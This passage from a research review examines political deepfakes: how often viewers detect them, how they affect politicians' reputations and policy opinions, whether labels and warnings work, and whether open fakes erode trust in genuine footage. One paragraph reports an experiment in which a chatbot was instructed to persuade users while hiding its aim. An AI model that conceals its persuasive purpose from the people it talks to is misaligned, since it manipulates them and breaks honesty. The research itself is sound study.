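| Doubted that it was authentic | 7.4% | 18.7% |
| Were sure that it was fake | 3.7% | 20.5% |
| Gave another response, such as an insult to Pelosi | 19.3% | 22.3% |

Although the technical quality was the same throughout, 41.8% of people who doubted an implausible speech cited artificial-looking footage, compared with 15.6% of those who doubted the plausible one. Implausible content seems to prompt viewers to look for flaws in the footage. Party allegiance made no significant difference to whether people recognised a fake.

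Other experiments produced the same pattern. When Barari and colleagues asked participants to pick out the fakes among eight news clips, only 21% identified a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one of Trump announcing his resignation before the election. The fake that most often deceived Groh's participants had Trump saying, in a cloned voice, that he had phenomenal respect for women. The genuine clip they most often mistook for a fake was of Barack Obama, caught on a live microphone talking to Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president.

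Political loyalties can determine whether people find a recording plausible. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on a fake recording of General al-Burhan, Sudan's army chief, which an Israeli news presenter posted in March 2024 as evidence that the general had ordered an attack on civilians. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Most people who distrusted the recording did so because the story clashed with their politics, and some accepted it as real but interpreted it to fit their views.

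Groh's results seem to contradict this, since people who read only the transcripts did barely better than chance. The fabricated speeches were probably hard to spot because they were ordinary presidential speeches with nothing strange to notice, whereas Hameleers and colleagues wrote two of their scripts to clash with what the public knew about Pelosi. The content of a speech helps viewers spot a fake only when the words are out of character for the politician.

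Advocates who depict a known opponent endorsing their cause, as Brad Thomas did for his bill in Georgia, can't rely on the implausibility of the endorsement to show viewers that it is fake. Voters who have never heard of the opponent won't notice the mismatch, and even with a politician as famous as Pelosi, more than a third of viewers believed the implausible versions were real.

Viewers get even less warning when the fake speech is one that advocates wish a politician would give. In the Belgian and Dutch climate videos, a prime minister speaks calmly to the nation about a danger that scientists have documented, and only the policy is new. These speeches are closer to Pelosi's appeal for unity than to her attack on her own party, although Pelosi had made similar appeals and Wilmès had not said what Extinction Rebellion wrote for her. If the American result carries over, more people will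 believe a moderate speech from a well-meaning advocate than an absurd one, and footnotes and sober wording, though responsible, will make the speech more deceptive.

Viewers who accept the footage as real may still doubt that the politician is sincere. The most common reason for doubting the plausible Pelosi video, which 40.0% gave, was that she did not mean what she said. Some participants agreed with the message but thought she was reading a script, and one felt "like she was saying this under duress". Similarly, a Belgian who believed the Wilmès video was real might have welcomed the citizens' assembly but concluded that the prime minister was only posing. In such cases, a speech that somebody else wrote makes the politician look like a hypocrite.

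### The effect on the politician's standing

Hostile fakes usually lower people's opinion of their target. In *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes* (Dobber and colleagues, 2021), viewers rated a Christian politician lower after seeing a deepfake that discredited him. The study also looked at microtargeting, which means aiming a message at a narrow group that is especially likely to respond to it. Attitudes towards the politician's party also fell in the targeted group, but that group was much smaller than the researchers had expected. The fake Warren scandal also made people more negative about her, though no more so than an ordinary attack ad did.

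Viewers who doubt a deepfake can still think less of the politician it depicts. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over a week in 2021. The details here come from Petrova (2026), *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who broke into the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an anti-immigrant monologue. Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine videos, but opinions of both politicians dropped, most of all among people who had liked them. In the United States, seeing the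 clip twice lowered opinions further without making the clip more believable. The effect had largely faded by the end of the week.

An Austrian experiment suggests that a video may leave an impression even on viewers who doubt it. In spring 2023, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler showed 802 people a Facebook post with a clip of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission (*Beyond Credibility*, 2025). One group saw part of a genuine interview about Christianity in Europe. Others saw it with a false caption, with audio spliced in from other interviews, or as a deepfake in which a voice imitator made her appear to say that Christian refugees from Ukraine were particularly welcome.

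Participants rated the deepfake about one point lower than the genuine clip for credibility on a seven-point scale. Those who saw it nevertheless agreed more strongly that von der Leyen wanted to give preference to Christian refugees (4.01 against 3.47 on a seven-point scale) and rated her integrity lower (3.54 against 4.06). The researchers found no significant evidence that the clip's credibility accounted for the false belief.

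A viewer who suspects that the Wilmès speech is fake could still come away with a vague sense that she favours citizens' assemblies, and asking viewers only whether they spotted the fake would miss this. In the von der Leyen case, though, the genuine interview had stressed Christian values, so the false claim exaggerated something she had really talked about. A fake position with no basis in the politician's record may leave a weaker impression.

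Experiments disagree about whether fake videos harm politicians more than fake text does. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), with 2,085 participants, found that fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal harmed an innocent politician's reputation, but written versions did not. It made no difference whether the videos were made with AI or simpler editing. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), an Irish experiment with 443 people, reports that deepfakes cut the intention to vote for a politician by up to 20% in some cases, but were not consistently more effective than text. According to *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025), an undergraduate made those deepfakes. They also planted false memories of the invented scandals.

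One explanation for the disagreement is that the politician in Dan's study was fictitious, so participants had no earlier impression to weigh against the video. Most Americans in 2020 already had some opinion of Elizabeth Warren. Advocates usually depict the most famous leader available, so the Warren result is probably the better guide to their videos. The picture would probably matter more in a campaign that uses a little-known minister.

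All these fakes showed the politician in a bad light, at least to part of the audience. A flattering speech may also lower some viewers' opinion of the politician. In an Austrian study by Weikmann and colleagues, participants with stronger anti-immigration attitudes judged von der Leyen more harshly after a deepfake showed her welcoming Ukrainian refugees. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, a speech that makes a prime minister admirable to climate activists would reduce her support among voters who dislike climate policy.

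### From the leader to the policy

Groh and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Wittenberg and others, which found that people were more likely to believe an event had happened when they saw it on video than when they read about it, but that video had only a minimal advantage in persuading them. An advocate who wants to convince viewers that a citizens' assembly is a good idea may therefore gain little from video itself, though a deepfake adds a politician's apparent endorsement.

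In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested how a real endorsement affects people's opinions. Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on a range of policies, so they could truthfully tell some survey respondents that he held the liberal position and others that he held the conservative one. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to adopt his stated position, whether it was liberal or conservative.

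If followers adopt a leader's stance when they learn of it truthfully, a fake endorsement that they believe should move them too. This is an inference, but some evidence supports it. Barber and Pope's respondents needed only to learn where Trump stood, without hearing him argue for it, and the Austrian deepfake shifted what viewers thought von der Leyen stood for. Researchers at Utah Valley University also report that deepfakes shaped voters' opinions as effectively as authentic videos did. Equal effectiveness does not show how large the effect is, since a fake that matches an unpersuasive real clip is also unpersuasive, but it suggests that viewers do not discount a fake that they believe.

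There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect from a fake. Trump has an unusually strong hold on his party, and few prime ministers in coalition governments have followers who would change their minds with them. A leader can also deny a fake statement within hours, and followers then learn from the denial that the leader does not support the policy. In the closest thing to a direct test, Americans who watched the fake clip of Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters thought less of her but did not view the riot more favourably. This is weak evidence that fakes do not change policy opinions, because most viewers disbelieved the clip and the position was extreme.

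People who know little about politics are a particular concern, because they were among the readiest to follow Trump and are poorly placed to notice that an endorsement is out of character. But among the Americans who looked through the imitation newsfeed in 2020, those who knew more about politics were no better than others at detecting the fake scandal. They did better only after the researchers had told everyone to look for fakes, and even then they classified just 60% of clips correctly.

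The inference does not cover videos that use a disliked leader. The Flemish social democrats' video of Trump depended on Belgians rejecting his advice on the Paris agreement. It could work on people who knew it was fake, since they already knew what Trump thought of the agreement.

### How many people would see it

Every participant in a laboratory or survey experiment sees the clip, but most people outside these studies never do. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* covers 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, the week of the vote. The researchers' detection software flagged 5.9% of the images as deepfakes. On X the share was 7.9%, but deepfakes drew 0.5% of the views there, and the politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. The accounts that posted the most deepfakes mostly had small followings.

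In a test on images from the same platforms, the software caught 77.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real pictures. Correcting for both errors raises the estimated share of deepfakes from 5.9% to about 6.6%, which does not change the finding that they attracted little attention.

The Canadian data are a weaker guide to fake speeches because the researchers examined only still images, not lip-synced videos or voice clones. A realistic fake speech would belong with the realistic fabrications, which attracted more attention than most political deepfakes. Organised advocates also have activists ready to share a video, as Extinction Rebellion did.

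A rough calculation suggests how many people an advocate's video could persuade. Suppose that the 100,000 views of the Wilmès video each came from a different person and that 69.6% of them believed the speech was real, the rate for the plausible Pelosi video. Suppose also that a third of the believers supported the prime minister and that one in ten of those supporters adopted her apparent position. The last two figures are guesses. The speech would then have won over about 2,300 people, which is very few in a national vote but useful to a petition that needs 25,000 signatures. It would also have left 69,600 people with a false belief about their own prime minister, or 30 for every person it won over.

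Better evidence could considerably change the ratio of people misled to people persuaded. A beloved leader would have more followers to persuade, and a clear disclosure would reduce the number of people misled, though it might also reduce the number persuaded.

### The missing experiment

Most of the political deepfakes that Wack and colleagues classified do not aim to mislead, but experimenters have mostly studied hostile ones that do. They have invented scandals for Warren and for a fictitious politician, and extremist or discriminatory remarks for Pelosi, Buma and von der Leyen. Groh used presidential speeches as neutral material for a detection test. A fabricated call for unity by Pelosi comes closest to an advocate's script, but the researchers wrote it to test plausibility and did not measure whether viewers became more supportive of cooperation between the parties.

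No published experiment appears to have measured people's support for a policy before and after showing them a fake endorsement made by its advocates. The effect of the Wilmès, Rutte and Albanese videos on public opinion is therefore unknown.

A simple experiment could test both questions. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch the fake leader, watch an activist read the same words, or watch nothing. They would then ask whether the footage was authentic, where the leader stood, what viewers thought of the leader, and whether they supported the policy, and repeat the questions a week later. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of borrowing the leader's authority. Extinction Rebellion Belgium made both versions of the Wilmès speech in 2020.

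## Do labels keep viewers from being misled?

An advocate can use a label to tell viewers that AI produced the material, to tell them that the event never happened, or to stop the content from influencing them. A label that does one of these may not do the others. An "AI-generated" label on the clips of James Talarico reading out his posts would have been accurate, but it could have led viewers to conclude wrongly that he never wrote the words. Viewers who know that a speech is fake may still be influenced by it. Legislators have mostly focused on disclosing the use of AI, as the European Union did when it required makers of deepfakes to disclose that they are AI-generated.

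### How many viewers notice a label

In 2024 Scott Brennen and his team at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed people online ads for invented candidates in county commission races. Some ads carried the label Michigan requires on deceptive political deepfakes, some carried the one Florida requires for any use of generative AI, and some had no label. About a thousand people took part, and as many as 37% did not recall any language about AI, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. That figure may overstate how many missed the label, because Michigan's wording refers to manipulation "by technical means" and never mentions AI. But Brennen attributed the labels' small effects partly to viewers not noticing them, in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).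 He made the same point about voters in general in July 2026, in an NPR report by Jackson (2026).

Other researchers have found the same problem with pictures. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Participants remembered poorly where the picture had come from. Type size also seems to matter. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, a trade body, tested a disclaimer on a mock mayoral ad, and many viewers missed it in small type, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*.

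Even if most viewers notice a label, many people can still be misled. In the earlier estimate, the Wilmès video misled 69,600 people without a label. If a third of them overlooked a label and the rest read and believed it, the video would still mislead about 23,000 people. People scrolling through a feed probably overlook labels more often than study participants who know that a researcher will question them.

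### What viewers conclude from the wording

The largest test of label wording used still images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one real social media post with an AI-made image that fact-checkers had found misleading, either unlabeled or with one of several labels in a small banner below the picture. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's central claim.

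| Label | Experiment | Change in belief, compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | October 2023 | −0.14 |
| "Manipulated" | October 2023 | −0.27 |
| "False" | October 2023 | −0.23 |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead | December 2023 | −0.28 |
| Generated with AI, and could mislead | December 2023 | −0.34 |

The changes are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely answers varied. A drop of 0.14 moves a typical participant from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a drop of 0.34 moves them to about the 37th. In the October experiment, "manipulated" reduced belief significantly more than "AI-generated" did, while the difference between "false" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. Participants rated "AI-generated" 0.38 standard deviations more helpful than "false" for explaining how the picture was made.

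People evidently treat "AI-generated" as a sign that a claim is untrue, although the label describes only how the content was made, so it can lead them to doubt true claims. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested 1,354 participants on true and false claims paired with human-made or AI-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims paired with AI images, but they also made participants more hesitant to believe true claims paired with AI images. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label on science posts lowered trust in correct information and raised the credibility of false information. If either result carries over to video, a viewer who reads "AI-generated" under the Dutch climate speech might reject the sea-level figures along with the fictional prime minister.

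In the New York University study, participants who saw Michigan's wording, which states that the speech or conduct "did not occur" but leaves the method vague, tended to guess that video editing was responsible. Participants generally thought of AI only when the label named it. Florida's wording, "created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence", names AI but does not state whether the event happened. Because Michigan's wording also includes the loaded word "manipulated", comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of telling viewers that the event never happened. None of these experiments tested a plain sentence such as "The prime minister never gave this speech."

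A label's wording also affects how viewers judge the maker. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite earlier research in which people assumed that content labelled "deepfake" or "manipulated" was intentionally misleading, but took "AI generated" to describe the method. An advocate who labels an openly fictional speech a "deepfake" may therefore lead viewers to think it was meant to deceive them.

A label's wording also makes some difference to sharing. In Wittenberg's experiments, an "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on people's stated willingness to share a post, but "manipulated" and "false" reduced it. An advocate might welcome a label that informs viewers without reducing a post's reach, though people would then also keep sharing any copy that had lost the label.

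### Warned viewers still rely on the video

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments to test what happens when viewers learn beforehand that a particular video is fake. They preregistered the experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses and methods in advance.

In the first two experiments, American participants watched a 60-second clip in which an invented local official, John Carter, appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers made the clip by using software to replace one actor's face with another's. A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine covered the incriminating words. In the third experiment, British participants watched a two-minute video, made with generative AI, in which an invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer,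 confessed to eating meat.

Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short explanation of the term. Others read only a general reminder that deepfake videos exist, or received no warning. Everyone then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with "impossible to say" at the midpoint, and explained their rating in their own words. The table shows the share who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

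| What participants saw | Experiment 1 (175 Americans, 2022) | Experiment 2 (275 Americans, 2023) | Experiment 3 (223 Britons, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | Not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | Not tested | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Control version with the words covered | 12.0% | 10.4% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the average guilt rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 after the specific warning and −0.29 in the control group, so the warning removed about 63% of the video's effect. Warned participants still rated guilt 0.60 standard deviations higher than the control group. Those groups had only 34 and 48 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.05. In the first experiment, which had larger groups, the gap was 0.96 standard deviations. The third experiment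 had no control group, and its warned participants averaged 1.04, compared with 2.00 for people who watched a genuine recording of the same confession without a warning.

The video still influenced many participants who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants believed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the third experiment, 15 of the 30 who believed the warning did the same. Participants in the first experiment who watched the video with the warning also judged Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did, by 1.02 standard deviations.

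The most serious doubt arises because Carter and Palmer are fictional. Participants had almost nothing to go on except the clip, so some may have treated the fake confession as part of a story they had agreed to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, although no participant's explanation suggested such confusion. Real viewers know something about their prime minister from other sources, which should shrink the remaining effect but probably doesn't eliminate it, as the Austrian experiment with Ursula von der Leyen suggests.

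A larger follow-up had a similar result. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident, and most watched a deepfake in which a witness accuses a local politician of being the driver. The warning was stronger than Clark and Lewandowsky's because it added that the content was likely false, and it stayed on screen by itself for at least five seconds. Warned participants still thought the politician guiltier than people who saw no video did. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the unflattering introduction together only halved the video's effect.

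Spearing and colleagues suspect that a retraction leaves a gap in people's understanding of an event, which they fill with whatever information they have. The fake gave viewers a culprit for the accident. Retracting a speech about climate policy leaves no such gap, so warned viewers may find the speech easier to set aside. But a viewer who wonders where a quiet minister stands on citizens' assemblies does have a gap, and an advocate's video could fill it.

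### Labels and opinions about policy

Experiments on text suggest that an advocate's speech can still persuade people when it is labeled as AI-generated. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested labels on policy messages with 1,601 Americans. The label changed whom people thought had written the message but made no significant difference to how much it persuaded them, whatever the policy or the reader's party, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*.

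In the text experiments, messages that were not attributed to a politician lost little persuasive force when readers learned that AI had written them. A label should weaken a fabricated speech more, because part of the speech's force comes from the leader's apparent endorsement, and viewers who believe the label no longer have a reason to count that endorsement. This is an inference, since the experiments involved no politician's face or voice.

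Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an "AI-generated" label with and without a second kind of disclosure. Between 26 and 31 July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a fixed position. The researchers introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. A third saw no disclosure, a third saw a prominent label before and during the chat, and the rest saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which set out the position it would argue for, its method and its orders to hide its aim.

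Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure, by 13.1 points with the label, and by 6.3 points when participants also knew the chatbot's purpose and instructions. Of the participants shown the label, 97.8% recalled it afterwards, so few had overlooked it.

The experiment tested chatbots, not video. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label told them nothing new. Viewers of a realistic speech often do not know that it is synthetic, so a label could give them the most important fact about the clip. The result for disclosing intent is more likely to apply to video, because knowing who wrote a speech, and why, gives viewers a reason to examine it in any medium. An equivalent for the Belgian video would be a caption explaining that Extinction Rebellion wrote the words to win support for a citizens' assembly.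 The caption might reduce persuasion by less than half, because the chatbot's instructions included concealment, which participants may have particularly resented, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of the rest of the disclosure.

### Fakes that carry no label

Labels can make unlabelled material more believable. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labelling made participants more susceptible to false claims that came with human-made images, apparently because they had begun to treat a missing label as a sign of reliability. Those images were not AI fakes, so applying the result to unlabelled deepfakes is an inference, but viewers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to treat them differently.

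Honest advocates who label every video may unintentionally teach audiences to trust the many deepfakes whose makers don't label them. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and examined 500 by hand. The deepfakes they identified on politically or socially sensitive subjects had a median of 160,000 views, and only 33% carried a label applied by the platform. The researchers counted realistic fakes of any person or event, not only politicians, and deliberately sampled risky topics, so the share does not describe social media as a whole.

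Incorrect labels also mislead viewers. When Clark and Lewandowsky attached their specific warning to the genuine recording of Carter, participants leaned towards thinking it was fake, and their ratings of his guilt fell from 2.18 to 1.29. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that people's responses to pictures of faces followed an incorrect label more closely than the face's true origin. Clark and Lewandowsky's general reminder about deepfakes also lowered ratings of guilt for the genuine recording, without making participants surer that it was fake, so they advise against general warnings. Training viewers may be safer. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports improving people's ability to spot fake images by up to 13 percentage points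 without reducing their trust in real ones.

### What disclosure costs the maker

In the New York University study, labels made viewers rate the candidate who had used AI as less trustworthy and less appealing. Ratings fell among members of the candidate's own party and among viewers of candidates without a party. Supporters of the other party already rated the candidate so low that their ratings could hardly fall further. On attack ads, the label lowered opinions of the attacker but did not improve opinions of the candidate under attack, which Brennen had not expected.

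The political consultants' study tested two versions of its mayoral ad with the same script. One used no AI, and the other gave the candidate an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Some viewers of each version saw the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." Viewers recorded their reactions from moment to moment, and approval dropped sharply as soon as the notice appeared, even on the ad without AI. They also paid closer attention from then on. Campaigns & Elections gives neither the sample size nor the size of the drop, and consultants have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the drop is consistent with academic work. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it, whether or not the disclosure was compulsory.

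Disclosing AI use can hurt the makers of an ad, so they have a motive to do it faintly or not at all. In a survey of American campaign consultants described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 20% of Republican consultants thought it ethical to make an entire ad with AI without telling the public, compared with 11% of Democratic and 6% of nonpartisan consultants.

For issue advocates, the attack-ad result is probably the closest guide, because there too the maker and the person depicted are different. If it applies to them, a label on the Wilmès video would have lost Extinction Rebellion some goodwill and left opinions of her much as they were. The campaigners' supporters might forgive a technique they find clever, though the American losses came from the candidate's own side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no penalty from the "AI-generated" label, but participants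 who learned the chatbot's purpose considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. It is unclear whether such resentment spreads from a campaign to its cause.

### Where the disclosure goes and what survives a repost

None of these experiments compared versions of the same clip with the disclosure at the start, throughout, at the end, or in the caption, so any ranking of the four placements is partly inference.

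| Position | Related evidence from experiments | What a clip cut from the middle keeps (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | A warning alone on screen before the video reduces its influence but doesn't remove it | Nothing |
| Throughout | Viewers often miss small type, and large type lowers trust in the ad | The text, unless someone crops or covers it |
| At the end | Fact-checks after viewing do not undo all the harm to a politician's reputation | Nothing |
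| Caption only | Some viewers miss a banner directly below an image | Nothing, unless the person reposting it copies the caption |

Clark, Lewandowsky and Spearing's team compared an opening warning with no warning, but not with a later one. Their setting also favored the warning, because participants had to sit through it, while someone scrolling can arrive after it or skip it. The fact-check evidence Petrova reports concerns corrections from other people after the video. A maker who reveals the truth at the end of the same clip may do better, since the viewer has had less time to absorb the falsehood. But many viewers leave before the end, and those who stay may miss a faint line, as viewers did with the sp.a video of Trump.

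Continuous text is the only one of the four that normally stays in the picture when someone cuts the clip. However, the eye-tracking research on faces found that even a label in the bottom-right corner takes some of the viewer's attention. A label there is also easy to crop out, particularly when someone turns a wide video into a vertical one. Text across the speaker's chest would be harder to remove without ruining the shot, although software can now paint over that too.

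Viewers can miss a disclosure in a video's caption even on the original post. Rijsbosch and colleagues did not count captions as labels, partly because people scrolling casually do not always see them. Instagram and YouTube also put some of their own labels only in the description, one or two clicks away. Sharing a video within the same platform usually keeps the caption, but downloading the file and uploading it elsewhere removes it.

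A platform can sometimes restore the lost disclosure by reading provenance signals, which are hidden data or invisible watermarks that an AI tool adds to its output. On 21 September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues made 59 uploads of 17 files from ten AI tools to the four platforms. Fifteen of the files carried detectable signals, but within 24 hours the platforms had labelled only 36 of the uploads (61%). When the researchers downloaded the posts, the platforms had stripped most of the original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file. The test used fully generated scenes of a person in the street. Platforms may label lip-synced speeches less often, because the makers may use software that adds no signal.

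An audio-only voice clone has no on-screen text, so its maker can disclose only in speech or in the caption. One cut can remove a single spoken disclosure. Repeating it every half minute would keep it in most long excerpts but would interrupt the speech that the advocate wants people to hear.

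## Do openly fake speeches weaken trust in real ones?

A good disclosure keeps viewers from believing one false speech, but it doesn't help them judge the genuine speech they see a week later. An open fake may even make that harder, because it shows viewers that software can make a leader appear to say anything, and they may begin to doubt authentic recordings. That doubt would not hurt the advocates who made the fake. It would hurt voters who wrongly dismiss a genuine recording and anyone who later needs the public to believe one, such as a journalist with a leaked tape.

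Openly fake speeches would weaken trust in real ones only if watching them made people more alert to fakery in general and that alertness lowered their belief in genuine recordings. Researchers have tested the second step far more than the first. They do not appear to have published any experiment in which people watched an openly fake advocacy speech and then, some time later, a genuine recording of a politician.

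More doubt is harmful when viewers simply grow suspicious of everything, including real clips. Viewers who get better at telling fakes from real clips will doubt more fakes but no more real clips, which does no harm.

### Two early experiments

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick of Loughborough University published the first experiment on this subject in 2020, using a video that BuzzFeed released in April 2018. In the video, a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump, and then a split screen reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is supplying the voice. In a representative sample of 2,005 British adults, each person watched one of three versions and then answered whether Obama had ever used that insult about Trump.

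| Version | Answered yes | Answered "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Four seconds, with only the insult | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26 seconds, ending with the insult | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video, with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

Removing the reveal that the video was fake did not make people more likely to believe the insult, but it left more of them unsure. Unsure viewers reported less trust in political news on social media, even after accounting for their earlier trust. The estimated loss of trust through uncertainty was tiny, at 0.015 on a four-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned the videos but not the uncertainty, so the link between uncertainty and trust is only a correlation.

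The experiment is weaker evidence against open fakes than it may seem. People who watched the version that disclosed the fakery were less uncertain than those who watched the versions that hid it, so the result is mainly evidence against clips that have lost their disclosure. Every participant watched some version of the fake, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the full video made people more or less trusting than seeing no video.

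Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested whether warnings about deepfakes make people doubt real footage. In 2020 they showed 1,396 Americans an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Some of the clips appeared below a warning that software could now make people appear to say things they had never said. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the video was fake, on a seven-point scale. The warning raised the rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the real recording, so it made people more suspicious without making them better at detecting deepfakes.

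In the second experiment, 1,925 participants who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a genuine clip from a 2002 debate in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose. The warning increased the share who thought the clip was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also reduced by 14.1 percentage points the share who correctly believed that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

David Pocock's gambling videos in Australia ended with much the same message as this warning. But the American participants read the warning directly above the footage, while Pocock's viewers would see their next genuine clip hours or weeks later. Ternovski and colleagues did not measure how quickly the effect fades, and they caution that gentler ways of informing people might not cause the effect.

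Both experiments date from a time when deepfakes were a novelty, and only 4.1% of the British participants had seen the Obama video before. People who already know that deepfake software exists learn less from a warning, so a warning today might raise suspicion by less, from a higher starting level.

### How much viewers doubt now

The general reminder that Clark and Lewandowsky tested in 2023 had a similar effect to the American warning, lowering ratings of guilt after a genuine recording. More recent experiments measure how often people reject real clips when they have had no warning. Sarfraz and colleagues tested 87 viewers, who mistook 36% of the genuine clips and about half of the genuine landscapes for AI. The researchers concluded that people are biased towards assuming a clip is synthetic.

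Their own figures suggest the opposite. Half the clips were AI-made, but the same viewers identified only 57% of those and answered "AI" about 47% of the time overall, so if anything they leaned slightly towards believing what they saw. Xue and colleagues measured this leaning separately from skill and found it close to zero. Their averages imply that a typical viewer would label about 62% of AI clips and 36% of human-made ones as AI. People reject many real clips because they cannot reliably tell them from AI ones, not because they have come to assume that everything is fake.

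These rates probably exceed everyday suspicion, because the researchers asked about AI after every clip. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) reports that people moved their eyes differently when they were trying to detect fakes, but their eye movements did not differ significantly between real and AI-generated videos. When Groh and colleagues asked only what came to mind, participants voiced suspicion about just 6% of genuine videos.

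There is also some direct evidence that disclosure does not make people more worried about misinformation. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on material about a policy. The label made people rate the material as less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on their concern about misinformation online. That concern should have risen if labels on policy messages made people suspicious of everything. Results were similar for one-sided and balanced material. However, labelled video of a known leader may be more unsettling, and the experiment did not ask participants to judge genuine recordings.

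Surveys add little evidence because they mostly measure worry about fakes, and people can worry about fakes while still trusting real news. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an eight-country survey, published in 2024, in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. No representative survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured trust in genuine video of politicians. One of the four social media users interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* described struggling to correct a parent who had shared fabricated footage, and increasingly assumed that content was synthetic. Others feared that suspicion would weaken people's response to real events.

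### Who pays for suspicion

An example with invented numbers shows why genuine recordings suffer most of the harm. Suppose a viewer watches 100 political clips and doubts 60% of the fakes and 20% of the real ones.

| Fakes among 100 clips | Fakes doubted | Real clips doubted | Share of doubted clips that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 94% |
| 10 | 6 | 18 | 75% |
| 25 | 15 | 15 | 50% |

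If a viewer is three times as likely to doubt a fake clip as a real one, and the feed contains two fakes, about 94% of the clips they doubt are real, because the feed has so many more real clips. These invented rates are not far from measured ones. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), reviewers judged 60.3% of AI-made crisis clips and 22.8% of real ones to be generated. Xue and colleagues found viewers warier of real clips, and the rates their results imply raise the share of doubted clips that are real to 97% with two fakes and 84% with ten.

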